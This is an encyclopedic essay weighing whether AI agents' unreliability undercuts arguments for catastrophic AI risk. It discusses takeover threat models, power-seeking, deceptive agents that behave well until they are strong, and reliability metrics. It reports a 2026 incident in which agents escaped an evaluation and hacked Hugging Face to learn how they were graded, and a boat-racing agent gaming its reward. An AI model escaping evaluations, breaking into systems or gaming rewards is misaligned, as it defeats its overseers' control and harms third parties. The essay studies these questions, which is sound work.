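# AI agent unreliability and error compounding as an objection to AI risk arguments

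## What the risk argument assumes about AI agents, and how reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans, calls a tool such as a web browser or code interpreter, reads the result and acts again. Such agents now feature heavily in a long-running dispute about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One side fears that a system could pursue an unintended goal so competently that people could not stop it. Sceptics reply that agents lose track of long tasks, fail unpredictably and compound their own mistakes, so they fall well short of the competence this would require. The strength of this objection depends on how much competence the risk argument needs and on how reliability is defined and measured.

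### The argument and its competence premise

In its classical form the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system acquires a goal that its makers did not intend.
2. The system plans, which is to say that it selects actions by their expected effect on the goal.
3. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so plans for very different goals tend to include getting them.
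4. The system is competent enough to carry such plans through over many steps, even when people resist.
5. The world therefore moves towards the unintended goal, and people lose the power to correct it.

The objection disputes only the premise about competence. A person can accept the other premises and still deny that any agent built so far, or along the same lines, is a competent optimiser, meaning a system that keeps steering the world towards an outcome over many steps despite obstacles.

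Short versions of the argument tend not to state the premise that AI agents will be competent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, put the case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be very bad by human lights, and a set of such systems could take control of the future. Describing the systems as "superhuman" in the first step assumes much of that competence.

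*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a more careful version of the argument, which applies only to systems that meet three conditions. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and military or business strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to achieve them, and carries out those plans. It has strategic awareness if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware planner could work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent its own shutdown.

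In some respects these conditions are easy to meet. A system can meet them without maximising a mathematical utility function, planning all the time, or having an objective before someone gives it a task. Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner excludes a thermostat, which does no planning, but includes AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. AlphaGo still lacks strategic awareness, because it models nothing beyond the Go board.

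None of the three conditions includes a success rate. But Carlsmith adds that advanced capability should suffice to automate the tasks in question more or less fully. This requires reliability, because a job is not fully automated if a person must still check every result.

Carlsmith then builds an argument around such systems from six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be feasible to build them; (2) people will have strong reasons to build and use them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to make than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith gave all six premises together about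 a 5% chance of being true, and a year later more than 10%. Unreliability bears on several of them. It makes the systems harder to build, weakens the incentive to deploy them (few firms want an agent that fails unpredictably with nobody watching), and makes the step from damage to lasting loss of control less likely, but it doesn't make an agent's goals easier to get right.

Carlsmith also separates two sorts of harm. A plane crash or a reactor meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage is passive, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. An agent that deletes the wrong database does real but passive harm, since nothing works against the people repairing it. Much of the sceptical case is that this is the sort of harm to expect from error-prone agents.

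### From chatbots to agents

For some years, the most successful AI systems did not look like planners. A language model learns to predict text, and a chatbot built on one answers a question and stops. Carlsmith considered a model like GPT-3 that someone prompts for an excellent business plan, and concluded that it would not qualify as a planner because it generates a plan but does not select its output to promote an objective. Grace sketched a future in which demand is mostly for systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input in some known way and are not "trying" to bring anything about. She also described "weak pseudo-agents", systems that make some outcome more likely without searching for new routes to it. In a world of such tools, the classical argument would apply to very few systems.

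Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks changed that. A model attempts a problem by writing out a long series of intermediate steps, an automatic checker scores the result (the program passes its tests, or the answer matches), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring sequences more probable. Over many problems, this favours habits such as breaking a task into parts, checking results and backing out of dead ends. Models trained this way are called reasoning models; Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, identifies o1, released in December 2024, as OpenAI's first. The same method can be used on tasks whose steps include actions, such as running a command or editing a file, with the score depending on what the whole series of actions achieved. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions, but is harder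 to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review.

The old argument could now be applied to AI agents. Carlsmith's plan-writing model falls outside the definition because nothing connects its plans to action in pursuit of an objective. A similar model does have that connection if it is placed in a loop with tools and a task and trained on whether the task gets done. This training rewards outcomes, whereas earlier language models learned mainly to imitate text, and it could in principle reward unwanted ways of reaching those outcomes. Such an agent need not have any goal that outlasts the task. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning produces something closer to a bundle of reflexes than to a maximiser, and outcome-based training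 does not by itself prove her wrong. But because it is now harder to deny that AI systems plan, the argument depends more on how well their plans work.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test that illustrates the loop. It gives agents a shop's database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. The agent has to question her, look up the order, consult the policy and change the database. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct, and the grader compares that state with the one the agent produced.

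### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do in at least some attempts. Its reliability is how consistently and predictably it does those things, and how bad its failures are. A single benchmark score mixes the two.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), separates them by borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions and illustrates them with hypothetical cases like those in the last column.

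| Dimension | Question | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when someone repeats the task? | It grants a refund in three attempts out of five and refuses the same request in the other two |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes in wording, data formats or tools? | It books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" |
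| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | It reports 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | It deletes records when the worst acceptable error was a badly sorted list |

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm follows. It does not cover the agent's goals. Their safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the remaining 1% would still look good.

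Rabanser and colleagues describe all four dimensions as independent of raw capability, so a weak agent can be dependable within its limits and a strong one erratic. In the 15 models they tested, reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in capability. They accept that the two would coincide in a perfect agent, which would also be perfectly reliable, but point out that no current model is close to perfect. Imperfect agents with the same score can differ a great deal in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while another fails on a different set each day.

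They note in their impact statement that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals that its user does not share. This matters more for the risk argument than any of the scores, because it means that reliability in this sense should not reassure someone worried about misaligned goals. If the classical argument is right about the goals, a more reliable agent comes closer to satisfying the competence premise.

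### At least one success, or no failures

Two measures quantify the distinction. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers in code generation adopted it because automatic tests can identify a working program among broken ones. Yao and colleagues introduced a counterpart, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. It suits work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result.

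Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. Then

- pass@5 = 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8%
- pass^5 = 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

The same agent is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts but unlikely to succeed in all five. The first figure is useful for showing what the agent can do, and the second for deciding whether to leave it unattended. Which figure matters also depends on the threat. An agent looking for one weak point in a defence may need only a single success, if it can try again and recognise when it has succeeded, while an agent that must escape notice every day for a month has to succeed every time.

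The 70% in this example is the success rate on one task, whereas benchmarks usually report an average over many. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats each task as having its own probability of success for a given agent, and notes that an average does not show how those probabilities vary. Two agents that both average 70% can therefore differ greatly in reliability. If an agent has a 70% chance on every task, its pass@5 and pass^5 are the figures given above. If it always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three, both figures are 70%, and a user learns nothing new by repeating an attempt. The Princeton measure of outcome consistency distinguishes these two cases. It computes (2p − 1)² from each task's success rate p and averages the results over the tasks, so the first agent scores 0.16 and the second scores 1.

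*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, describes two ways to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. For an agent that succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, the simple method estimates pass^5 by raising the observed success rate of 70% to the fifth power, which gives 16.8%. The unbiased method calculates the share of possible groups of five attempts that contain no failure, which is 2,002 of 15,504, or 12.9%. The simple method gives estimates that are too high on average because chance variation in the observed rate increases the average of its fifth power, so pass^k figures based on different estimators are not strictly comparable.

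### The time horizon

Neither measure takes any account of how long a task is. The best-known one that does comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes at a stated rate of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, p, for a task that takes a person time t:

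p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, or h × (1/4)^(1/β). It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement of dependable work. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledges that getting better at very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because those successes flatten the curve. METR later checked its modelling choices and found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100% (METR, 2026).

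A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software, and when its researchers applied the method to operating a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task on METR's scale may take much less time for an employee who knows the code.

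An agent can be consistent on many individual tasks even when their length is close to its 50% horizon. METR examined GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed tasks had a 50% chance of success, pass^5 (the chance of succeeding on all five attempts) would be about 34% over the whole group. It would be 3% if every task had a 50% success rate. This agent was therefore considerably more consistent near its horizon than the 50% figure suggests, though a user would still need to know in advance which third a new task belonged to.

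Critics of the measure focus on what it leaves out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses some of the differences METR itself lists between its tasks and real work: software scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes. The last difference matters for any argument about compounding errors, because a test that rarely penalizes mistakes will overstate the reliability of an agent that makes many. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% success threshold and argues that a graph based on it does not address reliable performance at all.

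In its own note, METR partly agrees. It cautions that an X-hour horizon does not mean people can hand over all tasks shorter than X hours, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Safety-critical engineering requires far higher reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. METR cannot measure a horizon even at 99% reliability. It estimates that this would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with faults in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

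## The sceptical case that unreliable agents are not the optimisers the argument needs

Taking control of the future away from people would be a long project. A misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with what its makers or users intend, would have to hide its actions or withstand attempts to stop it, and change its plans whenever people responded. Sceptics doubt that agents as erratic as today's could do this.

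Proponents of the AI risk argument have defended its competence premise less than its other premises. Nintil's essay *Set Sail For Fail?* reports plenty of writing on why an advanced AI system might have harmful goals but little on how it would defeat humanity. Writers who do address how it would often resort to self-replicating nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman manipulation. The essay's author is not a sceptic, though, and considers every outright dismissal of AI risk flawed.

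### The argument step by step

Sceptics rarely lay out their whole argument, but most versions run roughly as follows:

1. To take control from people, a misaligned agent would have to carry out a long plan, adapt it as conditions changed, and avoid interruption.
2. One serious mistake can expose or wreck such a plan, so the agent would have to make very few of them.
3. Present agents make serious mistakes often, and neither they nor their users can predict when.
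4. Present agents therefore cannot carry out such a plan.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun expressed the second step of the argument as a well-known formula, in which the chance of staying on course falls exponentially with the number of steps taken.

So far the argument covers only existing agents. To extend it to future agents, sceptics add a premise about institutions or a premise about technology. The institutional premise is that organisations hand over important decisions gradually, so an agent with bad goals or bad judgement would cause visible accidents long before it had much power. The technological premise is that the mistakes come from how language models work, and more training of the same kind will not remove them.

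That leaves three possible conclusions:

- Today's agents cannot carry out a takeover.
- Unreliable agents will cause accidents that reveal their faults early.
- Agents built on language models will never be dependable enough.

Writers often move from one of these conclusions to another without the separate evidence each needs. A 50% failure rate on five-hour tasks would support the conclusion about today's agents, but it wouldn't show whether their successors will fail too, or whether anyone will notice those failures in time.

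### Reliability as a condition for getting power

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the most developed version of the institutional premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote it, also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society, but over decades.

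Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. On their account, the fear of losing control assumes that greater capability gives AI systems more power and that more power leads to loss of control. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make the systems' goals harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining power, and they think ordinary caution about unreliable products already helps to do so.

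Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving let them test in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. It took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap. They also see it in agents that book travel or handle customer complaints, whose mistakes do much less harm than car crashes but still too much for firms to let the agents learn freely on the job.

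Hospitals have their own reasons to be cautious about predictive tools. One from the health-records company Epic predicted sepsis accurately in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had used the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. In a famous thought experiment, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes all the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give a system access to consequential decisions until it had performed reliably in less critical ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would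 shut it down and redesign it. They also expect that agents trained with reinforcement learning to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

This filter works well against agents that are clumsy or take instructions too literally. It is much weaker against an agent that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, because such an agent would pass its early trials, and a more reliable one would pass them more convincingly. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI systems to detect deception, and protecting the systems an agent might attack. Those are reasons to think people could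 control a deceptive agent, but they don't depend on the agent being unreliable.

The authors call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, by which they mean the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Astronomers were in that position in early 2025, when they gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until more measurements resolved the question.

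In *New Paper*, the 2026 post that introduced their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that agents would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before people could sensibly leave them alone with high-stakes work, and doubted that agents built on language models were on course to reach it. Fortune's *AI agents are getting more capable but reliability is lagging* (2026) quotes the study as saying that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant "yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

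The post also lists ways its authors could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in about three years. The authors expect instead that each tenfold cut in failures will be as hard as the one before. On that view, getting from 90% to 99.999% would take four such cuts, the first being the move from 90% to 99%. The authors say time will tell whether this forecast is right.

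The thresholds describe what a prudent organisation should demand, so they limit an agent's power only if organisations actually demand it. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives reason to doubt that they will. Waymo first ran its self-driving cars with safety drivers in a sunny Phoenix suburb with a grid of new roads, and moved them to harder conditions once they had proved reliable there. AI companies have done almost the opposite with language-model agents, releasing them to the public while their reliability lags far behind their capability. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this problem and named the speed of adoption in consequential tasks as the measure to watch. In 2025 they had seen no examples of rapid adoption, but their analysis excluded military AI.

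Grace also argues that people who cannot verify what an AI system values or how it will behave have a reason to prefer a person with good tools, even when the system performs just as well. She expects this reason to matter less where agents have a large advantage over people with tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident about controlling AI. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they rejected the label of AI sceptics and said that their forecast of slow change does not depend on AI capabilities stalling. They also thought that controlling AI systems without aligning them "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The newsletter's response that September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, maintains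 that known methods would have prevented the attack. But it calls the control of agents an unsolved problem, and is only "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough in it.

Their forecast of slow change has been more consistent. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry, but he expects AI's large effects, good or bad, to take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between capability and impact.

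### Whether language models can plan

LeCun's objection is about the technology. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He sets out his position in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google.

In LeCun's account, planning requires a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A planner with such a model can search for a series of actions that leads to a given goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. A pure language model does no such search because it only produces its output one piece at a time. LeCun accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he considers this a very primitive kind of search. He also thinks the search should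 run over abstract representations of the world rather than over words.

His second complaint is that developers can train a model on common questions but not on the endless supply of unusual ones, so a system that seemed brilliant can fail at something basic because nobody trained it on that version of the question. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, similarly argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. A high average score therefore gives little assurance about the next unfamiliar case. Marcus's objection to METR's 50% threshold applies this complaint to agents. The complaint also applies to takeover, since no agent could train on past examples of one.

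Agents can partly substitute trial and error for a world model. A coding agent, for example, can run a program's tests instead of predicting whether an edit will break it. This works when actions are quick, easy to check and easy to undo, as they are in much software work. But a bid for power would probably include steps that an agent could take only once and could not rehearse. LeCun's objection is therefore stronger against an agent seeking power than against a coding agent, though how much stronger depends on how much of the bid the agent could carry out through ordinary software work.

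LeCun tells Manyika he has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, once researchers have made a few conceptual breakthroughs. He also expects people to remain in charge and tell these systems what to work on, even if the systems solve individual problems better than people do. The limits of language models cannot support that expectation. His own research aims to build systems with world models that can plan, and if it succeeds, those systems will come closer to satisfying the competence premise than anything he criticises today.

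### Whether a reliable agent would be an optimiser

Even if agents become reliable, Grace's point about weak pseudo-agents would still stand, because a system can be reliable without being an optimiser. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen rules, it could tidy a house every day, but it might be useless in a house with a different layout, and nothing in it would push it to pursue a single goal more consistently.

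Many arguments for AI risk assume that AI systems are pushed towards becoming maximisers. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes effort, so it has a reason to make them consistent, and perfectly consistent preferences are those of a maximiser. Grace doubts that this process runs so smoothly. In her example, a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it ranks oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples.

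She adds that the market may not want maximisers. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways, and AI buyers may too. An agent's goals may also be too short-term to make power worth having. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time accumulating resources. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposes a related "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently.

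Grace presents these as gaps in the risk argument that someone may be able to fill, and she describes what the world might look like if each gap is real. In her scenario for weakly goal-directed AI, systems make plans and do useful work but rarely do anything shocking. Later evidence counts against this. AI as Normal Technology says that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to find out how the evaluation was grading them, and breaking into another company's systems is the sort of strange new route to a goal that a bundle of reflexes should not find. Her point about short-term goals holds up better, since the agents' reported aim did not extend beyond the evaluation.

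### How much a takeover must get right

Even a determined optimiser might fail to defeat humanity because the task is so hard. People who worry about alignment often picture safe goals as a small target that developers will probably miss. The "bullseye" argument adds a second target, the ability to defeat humanity. A catastrophe requires an agent that misses the first target and hits the second. An agent with bad goals but insufficient abilities would fail, and people would respond with closer monitoring, stricter regulation and more safety research, making the task harder for the next agent.

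Supporters of the argument give several reasons for thinking that the second target is small:

- A takeover would draw on very different skills, among them hacking, persuasion, strategy and engineering. Training removes the flaws that hurt an agent's performance at its job but may leave others untouched, much as Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracies never hurt his chess.
- Some steps would be impossible to calculate in advance. The agent would have to experiment, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.
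- An agent that waits until it is stronger may find that a newer system with different goals has overtaken it. That gives it a reason to act too early.

A plan with five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, has about an 8% chance of succeeding if the steps are independent, but they probably aren't. The skills they require overlap a good deal with one another and with work that companies want agents to do, such as running large organisations. A planner whose first approach fails can also try another if nobody has noticed. And as Nintil points out, an army can win a war without being superior in every respect, so an agent would need only the right mix of abilities.

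Grace adds a different argument for scepticism, which is that human power comes mostly from large numbers of people sharing knowledge and working together. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system somewhat smarter than any individual would still be far from matching a whole society. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover by one system, though Grace acknowledges that the argument is weaker against a large group of systems working together.

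The bullseye argument also depends on what people do after a failed attempt. If developers respond by building a stronger agent with much the same goals, each new attempt will come closer to succeeding. The argument works only if safeguards improve faster than agents do.

### Who holds which conclusion, and what would refute it

| Conclusion | Who holds it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
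| Today's agents cannot carry out a takeover | Nearly all the sceptics; Skorburg says so most directly | An agent pursues an unauthorised aim for weeks while people try to stop it, and recovers from its setbacks |
| Unreliable agents will cause accidents that reveal their faults early | Narayanan and Kapoor; supporters of the bullseye argument | Organisations give agents control of consequential decisions before the agents have proved reliable, or an agent behaves well in small jobs and turns harmful in large ones |
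| Agents built on language models will never be dependable enough | LeCun; Marcus, in a similar form | An agent built on a language model plans dependably over long periods in situations unlike its training |

The conclusion about today's agents is the best supported, but any new release could make it out of date. Skorburg thinks the gap between capability and reliability protects people from a sudden takeover "for now" but will not last forever. In *AI's Reliability Gap* (2026), Witkin, the critic of METR's graph, argues separately that AI is unreliable and that it will remain so, and he expects this to limit its effects well into the future. The measurements by Rabanser and colleagues are good evidence that agents are unreliable now, but two years of slow improvement is much weaker evidence about the next ten.

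The conclusion about early accidents is harder to test, because the same incident can support either side. Hundreds of agents broke into a company's systems, which was a serious failure of control, but people found out and the agents did not take over anything of lasting importance. Better evidence will be whether companies restrict their agents after such incidents and whether the restrictions hold. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They regard tests in which people are persuaded to give money to charity as weak evidence on persuasion, since people often do that willingly. If either prediction fails, keeping agents under control will look harder than they assumed.

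Whether the conclusion about the method holds depends largely on what counts as the method. LeCun describes systems that generate many answers and select among them as "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). If such a system learned to plan dependably, he could credit the search and not the language model, and his claim about pure language models would be unaffected. But that claim would do little to reduce concern about AI risk, because companies can add search, tools and memory to a language model, and the danger depends on what the whole system can do.

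## The replies that reliability is rising and that harm does not require it

People who worry about advanced AI rarely deny that today's agents are erratic, but they dispute what follows from it. Some expect the problem to go away because developers have strong reasons to fix it. Others think a powerful system could be dangerous even if it behaves erratically. Still others expect agents to stay unreliable and see the unreliability itself as a danger. The first and third replies are in some tension, since anyone who expects dependable agents soon has less reason to fear accidents from undependable ones.

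### Why the gap might be temporary

An agent that needs watching saves its user only part of the work. A firm that uses an agent to reconcile its accounts must still pay someone to check them, unless the agent hardly ever goes wrong. Developers can therefore charge much more for an agent that finishes long jobs unaided. According to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all working hard on systems that reliably solve extremely difficult problems over long periods. The post equates such systems with the coherent optimisers of the risk argument. This is a critic's account of what the companies want, but the commercial incentive makes it highly plausible.

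Training also pushes systems towards reliability, since reinforcement learning on final results favours habits that carry an attempt to the end. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that smarter systems behave less coherently. In the discussion of the post, a reader agreed that less coherent systems would struggle to take over the world, but saw a further pressure towards coherence, because such systems would also struggle to compete with more coherent ones in the market, and possibly in training.

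On this view, the failures of today's agents are weak evidence about later ones, because the risk argument concerns the systems that companies hope to build, and today's models are steps toward them. The reply is hard to refute because its supporters can blame any failure on unfinished work. They should tell sceptics how slow progress would have to be, and for how long, before they would change their own minds.

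A strong incentive to make a system reliable does not guarantee success. Developers of self-driving cars had that incentive and still needed two decades. This raises the question of what could make the reliability of AI agents lag permanently.

The incentive to improve reliability might run out, because customers will pay for it only until the next improvement costs more than the mistakes it would prevent. If each tenfold cut in failures is as hard as the one before, as Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect, developers may settle for an agent that gets 99% of its tasks right while a person checks the important ones. Such an agent could be very profitable and still be far less reliable than a long covert plan requires.

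Training might also improve only some kinds of work, because software can score a programming task but not the handling of a diplomatic crisis. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes an extreme case in which a system gets better at everything except breaking unfamiliar problems into familiar ones. It could beat most people at most tasks and still fail at long, unfamiliar ones. The commenter thinks this possibility hardly matters, since companies are most eager to train the missing skill.

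Sohl-Dickstein suspects a more basic obstacle. Making a system pursue only one well-defined goal constrains its behaviour very strongly, and he expects the constraint to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more complex. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper that builds on his theory, adds that optimisers are vanishingly rare among possible systems. The LessWrong post replies that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training found them. Anthropic's own model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote this rebuttal.

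Coherence may become easier to achieve with time. Another reader in the 2023 discussion points out that hormones constantly adjust human motivation and that evolved brains are hard to modify, whereas an engineered system could use its abilities to make itself more consistent. Sohl-Dickstein similarly allows that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent, as people perhaps do when they form organisations with a mission. He would treat it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

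A lag in reliability could also last forever without limiting what agents can do. People give agents longer and harder jobs as the agents improve, so users will always see failures on the hardest jobs agents can attempt. An agent that failed at half of month-long projects would still disappoint its owner, but it would be far more capable of harm than one that failed at half of the jobs that take an afternoon.

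The commercial incentive is therefore a good reason to expect improvement, but it is weak evidence of how much agents will improve. It also doesn't answer the sceptics' claim about today's agents. Their claim that agents built on language models will never be dependable depends on at least one of these obstacles being real and lasting, which only measurements over several years could show.

### Power without consistency

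Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google Brain, objected to an assumption he saw in the usual argument, that a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", meaning it would behave far more coherently than any person or institution and pursue one well-defined goal to the exclusion of everything else. He tested this assumption with an informal survey of 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, which he explained as how well a single fixed set of goals accounts for an entity's behaviour.

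Entities that one group ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. This held for living creatures, organisations and AI models. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that building very intelligent machines is unlikely to produce superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal. He also called the survey a pilot and warned that the raters disagreed widely about coherence, though they mostly agreed about intelligence.

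Several critics suspected that the raters had measured simplicity rather than coherence. Lauro Langosco commented on the post that simple behaviour is easier to describe as maximising something. A ball rolling downhill, for example, can be described as minimising potential energy. Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes Langosco's comments with approval. Another commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will not pull the lever when it is short of water, so it hardly counts as pursuing a goal, but it seems coherent because it is so simple to describe.

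The pseudonymous writer gwern thought the argument fails even if the survey is accurate. It works only if a less coherent agent cannot harm a more coherent one, and such harm happens all the time. In gwern's parody of the post, an amoeba reasons that humans are too inconsistent to threaten amoebas, although people kill amoebas without noticing when they pour bleach down a drain. The United States Congress ranked near the bottom of the survey for coherence, but it still passes laws that bind everyone who took part in the survey.

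gwern allows that a weaker claim might survive, namely that an incoherent agent is somewhat less dangerous than its power would suggest. But whoever makes that claim must say how much less. They must also show that ordinary estimates of an agent's power don't already include the effect, since a system that keeps undermining itself will already look weaker.

Langosco proposes asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. Humans are inconsistent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never arise unless someone was trying to make them. He sees misalignment as a worry about any system that pursues objectives, even complicated or hard-to-understand ones. Jakub similarly argues that if Congress, or a person picked at random, suddenly had the power to achieve almost anything, either would still gather resources and protect its position.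 Seeking power therefore takes some coherence, but much less than supercoherence.

Sohl-Dickstein had already conceded a good part of this. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly a product:

effective capability ≈ total capability × share of it applied coherently

If total capability grows tenfold while the coherent share falls from 80% to 40%, effective capability still grows fivefold. Incoherence protects people only if it grows fast enough to cancel the gain in raw ability, and Sohl-Dickstein wanted researchers to test experimentally whether it does. One reader of his post thought the objection already failed, because the classical arguments still work with "intelligence times coherence" in place of "intelligence".

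These replies succeed against the idea that harm requires a single consistent goal. They are less effective against the objection from unreliability, because coherence in Sohl-Dickstein's sense is different from reliability. Congress has conflicting aims, but courts and agencies apply its laws fairly dependably. An agent could instead have one clear aim but make a task-ending error every few hours. Langosco warns about systems that are "good enough at achieving outcomes", which assumes that such errors do not stop them.

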